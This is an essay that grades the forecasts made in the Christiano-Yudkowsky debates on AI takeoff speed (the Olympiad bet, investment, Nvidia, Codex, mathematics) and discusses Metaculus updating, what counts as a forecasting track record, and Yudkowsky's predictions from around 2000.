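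Before the result, Christiano wrote that he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, if Yudkowsky won. The second change is a Bayes factor of about 2.3 in favour of a hard takeoff, slightly more than the credit he offered Yudkowsky. So we can't cite Christiano for the claim that the medals have nothing to do with takeoff.

But he also said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. In the same post, he said the bet was a poor test of his general view because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He expects smooth progress in crowded and profitable fields, but few people had worked on theorem-proving and there was little money in it. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked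 in.

It is hard to see why such a test should move anyone from 30% to 50%. Christiano explained that an early gold would suggest takeoff depended more on social facts and bursts of engineering effort than on gradually scaling up models. That inference is reasonable if a lab wins gold soon after it starts trying. It is less convincing for 2025, because DeepMind had already come within a point of gold the year before.

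A good forecast reflects well on the forecaster, but it supports his theory only if it follows from that theory. Yudkowsky based his 16% on a feeling that theorem-proving was ready for a breakthrough and a general belief that the future is hard to predict. Somebody who expected a slow takeoff could have had the same feeling. People who were surprised by the medals had mostly misjudged the speed of progress. For example, Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems, by July 2025, and he had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

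The number of problems solved slightly favours Christiano. He had suggested a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the probability at 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50% or more, since Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past human level. The systems solved five. If Yudkowsky had said 50%, the result would favour Christiano by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5), but Yudkowsky never gave a number.

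The choice of problems also involved some luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, Christiano would probably have won the bet, even though AI would have been just as capable. He had worried about this in 2022, as had a reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest. The reader expected that an AI could win gold by solving the easier problems while still being far from able to solve the hardest.

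### Trillions of dollars

Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He made this guess while describing the trillions in investment and revenue that Yudkowsky thought were ruled out.

Investment has moved a long way towards Christiano's picture. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that planned spending was up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The total for the two years is more than $1.1 trillion. Not all of it is for AI, and buying computers is not research, so a strict judge would say that Christiano's trillions in research have not arrived.

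Revenue is much further behind. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, 2026) relied on only one source. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue was running at roughly $135 billion a year. Nvidia earns far more from AI, but much of that is the investment we have already counted, recorded as Nvidia's sales.

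The outcome that Yudkowsky prohibited has not fully happened, but it looks much less remote than it did in 2021, which counts against such a strong prediction. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he allows for one exception. AI could attract huge investment if it made huge profits in some area that regulators couldn't effectively block, as Bitcoin had. Chatbots and programming tools face few rules of the kind that slow down medicine or housing, so Yudkowsky can say that the investment fits the exception he described. But he said explicitly that he didn't consider this the most likely course of events.

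He also said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. By October 2025, OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that he expected adoption to be slower than it was.

Christiano said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Growth of 77% is very fast, but far short of that tenfold increase.

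During the EfficientZero conversation, Yudkowsky used an analogy to explain a deeper reason he doubted that general AI would attract so much money early on. An investor who owned the evolution of cheetahs and wanted them to run faster might copy falcons, but he wouldn't copy early humans, who were slow. Humans became faster than cheetahs only once they were clever enough to build vehicles, and by then they had practically taken over. Similarly, investors might pour money into narrow, profitable programs and ignore the research that leads to general intelligence until it is too late.

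Christiano answered that AI would be valuable for speeding up research well before it could take over. He said that anything close to transformative AI would have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and called this one of his much more confident predictions. By 2026 the most general systems were also the ones companies spent most on, as Christiano expected. Yudkowsky could reply that language models correspond to the cheetahs in his story, and that the dangerous kind of AI is still an obscure prototype. His view allows this, and nobody has ruled it out so far, but today's investors no longer much resemble the one in his story.

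### Nvidia and Codex

Christiano thought Nvidia was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make, because it was so far ahead of its competitors. He predicted an eventual move away from such chips and said Nvidia "can't maintain that markup". Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 65% in the year to January 2022 and 75% in the year to January 2025. Across the whole company, its prices therefore rose from about 2.9 to 4 times its direct costs.

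He was also willing to compare Nvidia's shares with those of TSMC, which makes its chips. In the four years after the conversation, Nvidia's shares rose roughly eightfold and TSMC's a little more than doubled. Nvidia's sales also kept growing. Fortune (2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion*, reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026.

Christiano gave no deadline, but his prediction was wrong over any period he is likely to have had in mind. Competition has grown, however, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips. Christiano's mistake doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor, because Yudkowsky said he had no competing prediction. But it does show that Christiano could badly misjudge the economics of AI even where he had thought about them and invested his own money.

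His forecast for Codex was too cautious. If revenue had reached $10 million in 2021 and doubled each year, it would have been $80 million in 2024. Codex's main product was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that Microsoft began charging for in 2022. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub was earning perhaps $200 million to $300 million a year in 2018.

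Later programming tools grew faster. Anthropic said that Claude Code was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. On Christiano's curve, revenue from Codex would not reach $1 billion until 2028. Claude Code is a different product, but it belongs to the same line of technology.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed two versions of a bet on Codex. Yudkowsky would have won either one, provided he took the high side of Christiano's over/under. This was probably his best chance to win a bet relevant to how suddenly AI becomes valuable, but he was reluctant to take it. We can't give him credit now, because stagnation would not have surprised him either.

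### Mathematics and science papers

In 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that GPT-4 or GPT-5 would write correct science papers. Ngo thought mathematics might be an exception to Yudkowsky's view of science, because an AI could perhaps do it by combining many learned patterns, without the deep general reasoning that Yudkowsky considered dangerous.

AI has since become extremely good at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems collected by the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5% of its hardest tier. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fourteen months later. (Epoch had corrected the set in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

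These problems have known answers, but a paper is supposed to contain something new. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such proofs are much stronger evidence than peer review, which Yudkowsky didn't trust. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

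Empirical science is harder to check in this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

None of this shows that Yudkowsky was wrong about GPT-4 or GPT-5, since these systems came after both. In 2021 those names referred to models nobody had built, and he didn't say how much human help a paper could involve or who would judge it. He may well have been right about what he literally said. But if he meant that AI would not produce correct new research until it was close to ending the world, the mathematical papers are evidence against that.

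Ngo was right that AI could become very good at mathematics while remaining unable to take over the world. Whether its mathematical reasoning is shallow remains unresolved, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was produced, and neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had described an experiment that would distinguish shallow reasoning from deep.

Yudkowsky suspected that the methods of 2021 would stall below the 10th percentile of human intelligence. That looks wrong if current systems use the same methods. These systems are still large neural networks, but developers now also train them by trial and error to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky could call this training a new method, and he hadn't said what would count as one.

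### Quick forecasts for 2024

Towards the end of the EfficientZero conversation, Christiano offered to forecast almost anything in AI, and Yudkowsky asked him about translation in 2024. Christiano's middle estimate was real-time translation about as good as that of a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought translated speech would probably exist too, but that ordinary video calls would not include either kind of translation because it would be too awkward to use.

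He was right about the quality. OpenAI demonstrated spoken translation between two people in May 2024. Zoom and Microsoft Teams already offered translated captions in video calls by then, so he was too pessimistic about convenience. He had also guessed a price of about one cent a word, but a language model could translate a word for a tiny fraction of that.

Christiano gave Tesla one chance in three of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. At the end of 2024 Tesla still required drivers to supervise its system, and Waymo was selling driverless rides in only a few cities. Christiano's numbers implied a 60% probability (2/3 × 0.9) that neither would happen, so he did reasonably well.

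These were ordinary forecasts that he made without much thought, as he said himself, and they don't show that he understands takeoff. But Yudkowsky, who had asked the questions, gave no probabilities of his own, so nobody can say whether his forecasts would have been better.

### Whether progress has been smooth

Christiano expected AI to improve steadily in any field where many people were trying. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is a rough check on this. The best system scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch found that the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it has risen by about 15 points a year since then.

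The research group METR instead measures the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. It bases length on how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

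METR later found a modelling error that had raised its recent figures by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. The tasks could therefore have missed a sudden jump in 2026.

Both measures show rapid progress that sped up around 2024, but no leap from nothing. This is closer to what Christiano described. But an average over many benchmarks will look smooth even when individual abilities arrive suddenly, as Gwern had pointed out about GPT-3. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from nearly impossible to nearly finished in fourteen months. Christiano had predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but he never said how slowly. In competition mathematics, it went from well below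 a bronze medal to gold in about four years.

Yudkowsky's view allowed for smooth progress. In his notes on "Takeoff Speeds" he wrote that some part of the process always looks continuous, and that the world "is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". After conceding the point about EfficientZero, he added that even jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time. He said Christiano would win a little credit in most weeks, and that he would win back more every year or two.

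Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that Christiano gives each week a 0.5% chance of a real jump and Yudkowsky gives it 1%. After 100 weeks without a jump, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of about 1.7. If one of those weeks had a jump, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky instead, but only by a factor of about 1.2.

Yudkowsky did make a prediction that people could check. If his view is right, there should have been between two and five jumps from late 2021 to late 2026, each large enough to make up for all the quiet weeks before it. ChatGPT, the models that reason at length and the recent results in mathematics are obvious candidates. But Christiano could argue that each followed from steadily improving models, and since the two men never agreed on how to recognise a jump, we would be choosing the examples after the fact.

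### Statements too vague to grade

In the comments under Christiano's post on the Olympiad, Yudkowsky listed three events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers such as Mike Blume earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years before the end, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. None of them has happened. Christiano didn't expect the first or the third either, at least not before the dangerous period was over, though he said he didn't know how good a programmer Blume was. He thought they might disagree about training runs costing $1 billion. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that companies were already training models at roughly that cost, but Yudkowsky had not given a probability for such runs.

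Christiano replied by offering a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, with the growth clearly due to automation. It's a good forecast, with a number and a date, but nobody can grade it yet, and Yudkowsky could win early only if the world were close to ending.

Much of what Yudkowsky had imagined for 2031, short of the core of generality, had arrived by 2026. Driverless taxis were operating in several American cities, programming tools had improved enormously, and people were arguing about whether chatbot companions harmed teenagers (he had mentioned a moral panic about such companions). The list, which he wrote late at night in 2021, was perceptive. But he offered it as a list of things that wouldn't surprise him much, and he didn't say that their absence would surprise him.

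Yudkowsky's remark to Ngo about a long period in which AIs can converse and run companies but do little science is no easier to grade. GPT-4 could hold a humanlike conversation in 2023, and AI was producing new mathematics by 2026. The grade depends on whether he would count three years as a long period, and on when, if ever, we decide that an AI could run a company.

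## What counts as a forecasting track record

Yudkowsky and Christiano attached no probability to most of what they said in 2021. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, posted on LessWrong on 20 May 2022, the Metaculus user Jotto999 argued that such remarks can't form a track record, however good they look later. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit every time the market falls.

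For questions about dates, Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community median, the date by which the community thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In April 2022 the median for a weak form of AGI moved about five years earlier. Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you jumped to six years earlier. He wondered whether Metaculus would do better to predict what its forecast would be in three years.

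In May DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. The median then moved earlier by a similar amount. Yudkowsky marvelled at "what strange inputs other people require instead of the empty string", meaning that others could have reached the same conclusion without any news. He said he had not changed his mind.

Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky was mocking people who publish forecasts while publishing none himself. He also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that he had come off better than Hanson in their 2008 debate, and to his advice that Christiano start building "a track record like this".

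### The four requirements

Jotto999 gives forecasters credit only if they register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, assign probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

Forecasts should be recorded when they are made because people are more likely to remember the ones that came true. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. If he did say it, the remark was perceptive, since AlphaGo was still eleven years away. But the commenter didn't write it down until 2022, and would have had little reason to mention it if AI had stalled after AlphaGo.

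The remark about Go is also ambiguous, since nobody can say how much progress counts as "real". Jotto999 thought many people were complacent about this because they imagined AGI would be so dramatic that everyone would recognise it. Even the Metaculus question on AGI had gaps that might have made it impossible to resolve, and Barnett had proposed fixes. Christiano shared the worry and said he could easily see someone arguing that AGI already existed. He preferred to forecast a "technological singularity", which he sometimes defined, half joking, as capturing more than 1% of the sun's energy.

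Probabilities separate people who would otherwise seem to agree, as Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% did in the Olympiad bet.

If 100 pundits each guess five coin tosses, about three will get all five right by chance. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues describe a study that ranked 68 stock-market forecasters on 6,582 forecasts. The study did not adjust for how many forecasts each person made, which can distort a comparison, and some had made only a handful.

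Yudkowsky had made far fewer. A public register of bets listed two losses for him and no wins. In one, he had staked 1 against 20, so he needed to win such bets only about 5% of the time to break even, and a single loss is very weak evidence about his forecasting. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. Jotto999 praised him for betting with Christiano and with the economist Bryan Caplan. The bet with Caplan is $100 at even odds, adjusted for inflation, on whether the world will end by 2030. Readers can infer little from it about how likely Yudkowsky thinks that is, because money is worth nothing to him if he is right.

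Yudkowsky had said he didn't name years because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions", and because he thought talk of dates was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that forecasters improve with practice, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found, and that Yudkowsky can't know whether his intuitions are good without testing them. He also found the concern for mental health hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's years of telling people they were doomed.

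Some of Yudkowsky's defenders said that questions about the next three years can't show who will be right about the next thirty. Jotto999 replied that perhaps nobody can forecast thirty years ahead well, but anyone who can is more likely to be among the people who have shown good calibration over three. This is a good reason to make short-term forecasts, but it is still unclear how much they tell us about someone's judgement of human extinction.

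### Whether a rational forecast can drift

Kokotajlo thought the essay was unfair to Yudkowsky. He said he would have laughed if Yudkowsky had claimed a better forecasting record than Metaculus, but the quotations contained no such claim, and Yudkowsky barely had a record to compare. Jotto999 accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right that Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato combined components that researchers had already published.

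Zack Davis, another commenter, suggested that "six years earlier" referred to AlphaGo's victory in 2016. On his reading, Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning worked, while Metaculus users needed to see several impressive systems in 2022 to conclude the same. Davis still found it infuriating that Yudkowsky sneered without a track record of his own.

David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, gave a more mundane explanation. To settle the question, one system had to pass both language tests and a game-playing test, and he had doubted that anyone would bother to build one that did both. Gato combined language and game-playing, so he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. The community's forecast had been 2042. Johnston's change was sensible even if he learned nothing about how soon AI would become powerful, and someone who cared only about that could sensibly ignore the news.

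Yudkowsky's joke relies on a real principle, that your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If you expect that average to be higher next week, you should raise your probability now. But Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that this fixes only the average, so you can still predict which way a forecast will usually move. He imagines giving Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election a few months before the vote. Good news would raise this to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%, but the forecast will usually rise.

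A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of forecasting whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will come up zero. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after the first day, 57% after the second, and 10% before the last roll. A graph of such a run shows the forecast only going down, but it was right each day, because the next roll also had a one in ten chance of sending it to 100% (0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65.1%).

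The same essay tests about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus for predictable movement. On most of them, a rise one day made a fall slightly more likely the next, probably because the forecasts were noisy. On the busiest questions, movements tended slightly to continue for a day, but not over two days. This is reassuring about Metaculus in general, but it can't show whether its users were six years late about AI.

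Yudkowsky was mocking a median, and medians behave differently from probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will arrive in 2030 and a 60% chance that it will arrive in 2060, the median is 2060, because that is when the cumulative probability first reaches 50%.

| What the forecaster knows | Chance of 2030 | Chance of 2060 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 60% | 2060 | 2048 |
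| After mildly encouraging news | 57% | 43% | 2030 | 2043 |
| AI will arrive in 2030 | 100% | 0% | 2030 | 2030 |
| AI will arrive in 2060 | 0% | 100% | 2060 | 2060 |

Once the forecaster learns the truth, the median will be either 2030 or 2060, and the average of these, weighted by their chances, is 2048. So the forecaster should expect the median to move 12 years earlier on average, and knows that it can't move later, even though 2060 is the correct median today. The mean doesn't drift like this, since it is 2048 today and will still be 2048 on average after the forecaster learns the truth.

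In the second row, the news is only twice as likely if AI arrives in 2030 as if it arrives in 2060 (a Bayes factor of two), but the median moves by thirty years. A large shift in a Metaculus median therefore doesn't prove that its users had been badly wrong.

This doesn't prove that Metaculus users had been right either. Real forecasts spread probability over many years, so the true date is about as likely to fall before the median as after it. If AI's arrival were like rolling a 1 on the 20-sided die, with one roll a year, the median would move one year later for every year that passed without AI. The example with two dates shows only that a median can be expected to move earlier even if nobody has made a mistake. To tell whether Metaculus users had made one, we would need their whole distribution, and preferably many similar questions with known answers.

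Medians can also mislead people who compare several questions. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* noted that the median gap between two events need not equal the gap between their medians, even if every forecaster is consistent. For example, suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which weak AGI arrives in 2027, 2030 or 2040 and strong AGI follows 10, 1 or 2 years later respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2037, seven years apart, but the median gap is two years.

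Movement in one direction is still some evidence that forecasters update too slowly. One reader of Lewis's essay guessed that the pattern on Metaculus is twice as likely if its users update slowly as if they update correctly, though he admitted he had made the number up. In the interview *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says people might instead update too much, by reacting to every impressive result and forgetting to make small corrections in the weeks when nothing happens. He also reports that the median fell among people who had already forecast on the question, so newcomers alone did not cause the shift.

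A forecaster can often be ahead of the crowd and still be less accurate. Lewis imagines ten events, each of which the crowd correctly gives a 90% chance. An overconfident forecaster gives each a 99% chance, and nine of the ten happen. On those nine, the crowd moves towards the forecaster's 99% as the evidence comes in, which looks like foresight by the forecaster. But the average squared difference between forecast and result is 0.098 for the forecaster and 0.090 for the crowd, and a lower score is better.

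### Yudkowsky's claim to a successful prediction

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had implicitly predicted that Metaculus's date would move again when he asked in April what it would be in three years, and that it moved within a month. He claimed this as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one", and added that it was not a good look for him to have understated his position yet again.

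Eli Tyre objected that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and most likely everyone would have forgotten the remark. Another commenter, artifex, said the prediction was too easy. He gave an 80% chance that the median date for general AI would move five years earlier at some point within the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years later. Both happened. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time later.

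If an ordinary observer would have given the prediction an 80% chance, Yudkowsky could gain a Bayes factor of at most 1.25 from it (1/0.8), even if he had been certain. In the longer run, the date moved the way he implied. Metaculus's list of questions for July 2026 put the arrival of the first general AI system in October 2032. He deserves some credit for the direction, but we can't say how much because he never said how far the date should move.

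### Scoring an old debate without numbers

Several commenters tried to judge whether Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson. Davis gave one clear example of Hanson being wrong. Hanson had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc, a database of hand-written common-sense facts, well before they could learn from random human writing, but language models learned from such writing first. Still, Davis said that judging whose worldview seems "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a forecasting track record.

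Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky's overall view from 2008 looked better than Hanson's. Hanson had based his estimate of about 300 years on asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human level. Melanie Mitchell had told him that analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind she had worked on, and it solved nine.

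But Christiano thought other parts of the debate had gone badly for Yudkowsky. One question was whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, but by 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky had also implied that AI would spend little time between mediocre and excellent human performance, a claim Christiano thought was faring poorly in field after field.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about the small group. He said OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of ten to keep advancing the frontier. Christiano replied that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but that it was nowhere near taking over the world and newer projects were bigger. Both men could therefore cite GPT-2 as evidence for their views. Christiano remarked that the argument mostly reinforced Jotto999's point, and Habryka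 agreed to look for better-defined questions.

Habryka's expectation was still definite enough for evidence to count against it. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors. Habryka called this counterevidence and said he had moved away from his earlier view, although he still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders. People can therefore learn from informal claims, provided that whoever made them is willing to say when they turn out to be wrong.

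### Bensinger's complaint about double standards

Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought Jotto999 had exaggerated Yudkowsky's claim. He thought Yudkowsky had said only that one Metaculus estimate was wrong, and that a physicist can think an estimate about physics is wrong without claiming to be a great forecaster. Christiano disagreed, saying Yudkowsky had claimed many times to predict things better than other people and had used this as a reason to dismiss their arguments.

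A month after the essay, Garfinkel published his own, listing some of Yudkowsky's past forecasts that he thought had gone badly. Jotto999 shared it on Twitter. Bensinger accused him of a double standard, because Jotto999 had said that only scored forecasts make a track record when Yudkowsky cited informal successes, but was now sharing informal failures as if they counted toward one.

Bensinger thought Jotto999's narrow definition of a track record was strange. The chemist Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later recommended enormous doses of vitamin C on poor evidence. Both are evidence about Pauling's judgement, but neither would count as part of his track record under that definition.

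Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's list wasn't a forecasting track record either, and that he had never said it was. But he thought it was fair to point out statements that seem wrong when the person who made them claims to anticipate events well and avoids making forecasts that others can score. He said he would treat any financial pundit the same way.

This defends sharing the list but not every use of it. Someone who cites three informal successes invites people to look for informal failures, and finding a few shows that the successes may have been hand-picked. But those failures don't show that the person forecasts badly, because they may have been hand-picked too. One commenter noted that Garfinkel had openly chosen bad examples and concluded only that the record was mixed. Bensinger is right that people who would discount Yudkowsky's successes as vague and hand-picked should discount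 equally vague and hand-picked failures.

Bensinger and Jotto999 also disagreed about how much evidence a proper record would provide. Bensinger guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would supply 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well somebody reasons about AGI, and thought Jotto999 was treating them as more like 90% to 100%. He would change his mind a good deal if someone predicted progress in machine learning much better than he and Yudkowsky thought possible, because they believed such progress was mostly unpredictable.

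### Computers and rockets

Donald Hobson, another commenter, asked what Jotto999 would think of someone who said in 1970 that future progress would be in computers, not rockets. That person was plainly right and might have had good reasons, such as knowing that engineers could make computers far smaller but couldn't do the same with rockets. But Hobson thought the claim would be hard to turn into a precise question even now, because any wording can miss what the speaker meant.

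Jotto999 suggested a set of questions about different aspects of the claim. The 1970 thinker could have forecast each industry's share of the economy, how many people would own a computer, how many would fly in a rocket, and how the cost of a calculation would fall compared with the cost of lifting a kilogram into space. No single question captures the claim, but someone who did well on all of them would clearly have understood something.

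Suppose a thinker had only predicted, in a dated essay, that computers would matter more. This meets the requirement to register a claim in advance and partly meets the requirement of clarity, since almost everyone now agrees about what happened. But it is a single forecast with no probability, so we can't tell from it whether the thinker is well calibrated or whether the choice of computers was lucky.

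The essay deserves some weight as evidence of insight, but how much depends on how we chose the thinker. Suppose 20 technologies looked promising in 1970. A person choosing at random would have picked the right one 5% of the time. If a person with real insight would have picked it half the time, the essay favours insight by a factor of ten, provided we chose the thinker before we knew that computers would succeed. If we went looking afterwards for someone who had praised computers in 1970, we would have found somebody whether or not anyone had insight, and the factor would be close to one.

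Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky by recalling that he was warning about powerful AI when most people thought it was impossible, unimportant or at least fifty years away. People who were already reading Yudkowsky in 2009 can give him more credit for this than people who discovered him because AI had become important. That credit is for choosing the right subject. Christiano also thought AI would transform the world, so its importance isn't evidence for a fast takeoff over a slow one.

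In a comment that Bensinger quoted and endorsed, Elizabeth van Nostrand said that the most important problems often don't suit precise forecasts, and that people can have valuable models without being good at making them. An investor may know that a share is overpriced and still make no money, because they can't tell when it will fall. She also said that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, and that people who make vague predictions and take credit for whatever happens haven't earned it.

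David Manheim wrote in a later review that the essay focused far too much on Yudkowsky. Almost nobody with confident opinions about AI has a record that meets the four requirements, and most people who are confident Yudkowsky is wrong don't have one either.

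## Yudkowsky's forecasts from the 1990s and 2000s

The list of failures that Jotto999 shared comes from Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published on 19 June 2022. It contains six cases in which Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been dramatic and overconfident. He called two fairly clear-cut, because Yudkowsky had named dates that had since passed. Three were "somewhat disputable", since researchers still disagree about whether they were mistakes. The sixth was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account. Garfinkel had not read all the old texts in full, and he guessed there was a 50% chance he would want to correct something. Some of the originals are still online, and they are more cautious than his summary suggests in some places and bolder in others.

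### Extinction from nanotechnology

In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, in the sense of machines that can build almost anything atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, was predicting 2013. Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that somebody would deliberately misuse a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, so he badly wanted a superintelligent AI to arrive first.

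Nobody has built such machines, so the 2010 date was wrong. His claim about misuse is still untested because it concerns what people would do once they had them.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI" that would reach greater-than-human intelligence through recursive self-improvement. He called the creation of such intelligence the "Singularity", and aimed to achieve it by 2010, preferably 2005, to outrace the danger from nanotechnology.

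This document is more hedged than the passage Garfinkel quotes. Yudkowsky called 2010 the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, but added that it was "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would develop at a more relaxed rate. Someone can plan for an early deadline without predicting it. This distinction seems a better defence than his youth, though it doesn't excuse the guess of "no later than 2010" in the other essay.

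### Building general AI by 2010

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that his group's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a long rebuttal in the comments under Garfinkel's essay, Habryka pointed out that Yudkowsky had presented this as only a guess. He thought 2020 was not a crazy date to name in 2000, and that the range sounded more like a 70% confidence interval than a 90% one.

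An email from 17 January 2001 makes this defence harder to accept. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied to a man who had noticed that the expected date of the Singularity kept getting earlier, from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky kept 2020 as the end of his range, but said that 2025 now seemed so "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date that the man could rely on the Singularity having happened by then. A 70% interval leaves a 30% chance that the event falls outside it, presumably mostly on later dates, so someone who held such an interval would not find a date five years past its end ridiculous. Yudkowsky was confidently forecasting a Singularity by 2025, and the forecast failed.

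He also explained in the email that he had moved the date mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a set of ordinary computers wired together. He had changed his mind since *The Plan to Singularity*, begun no more than two years earlier, in which he said that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He proposed there to share the work among volunteers and a new AI industry. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private research team might manage with far fewer resources. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

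The work that followed did not lead to general AI. One project was Flare, a programming language described in 2001 as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Gwern, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought the premise was ludicrous and said almost nobody put any effort into Flare. The paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" discussed how to design a mind. By 2005 Yudkowsky thought a successor to its theory might let the AI project manage with only a few brilliant programmers.

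Garfinkel admitted that he hadn't properly read this paper, and he judged it mainly by the fact that nothing significant seemed to have come of it. Gwern objected that the paper wasn't wrong just because modern AI works differently, since Yudkowsky had never said that other approaches would fail, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they worked. That is fair, but Garfinkel's complaint still holds, because Yudkowsky thought his theory might enable a small group to build general AI, and it didn't.

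Yudkowsky sometimes attached a condition to his dates. In another essay of the period, he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of bringing about the Singularity in 2005 if somebody gave him $100 million a year. He never received that funding, so the claim is untested. The January 2001 email contains no such condition.

Garfinkel's two clear cases are also less independent than they look. Yudkowsky chose 2010 as the target for AI because of nanotechnology, and in the email he lists nanotechnology's unexpectedly fast progress among his reasons for predicting an earlier Singularity. Both forecasts failed partly because he overestimated how quickly technology in general was advancing around 2000.

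### The debate with Hanson

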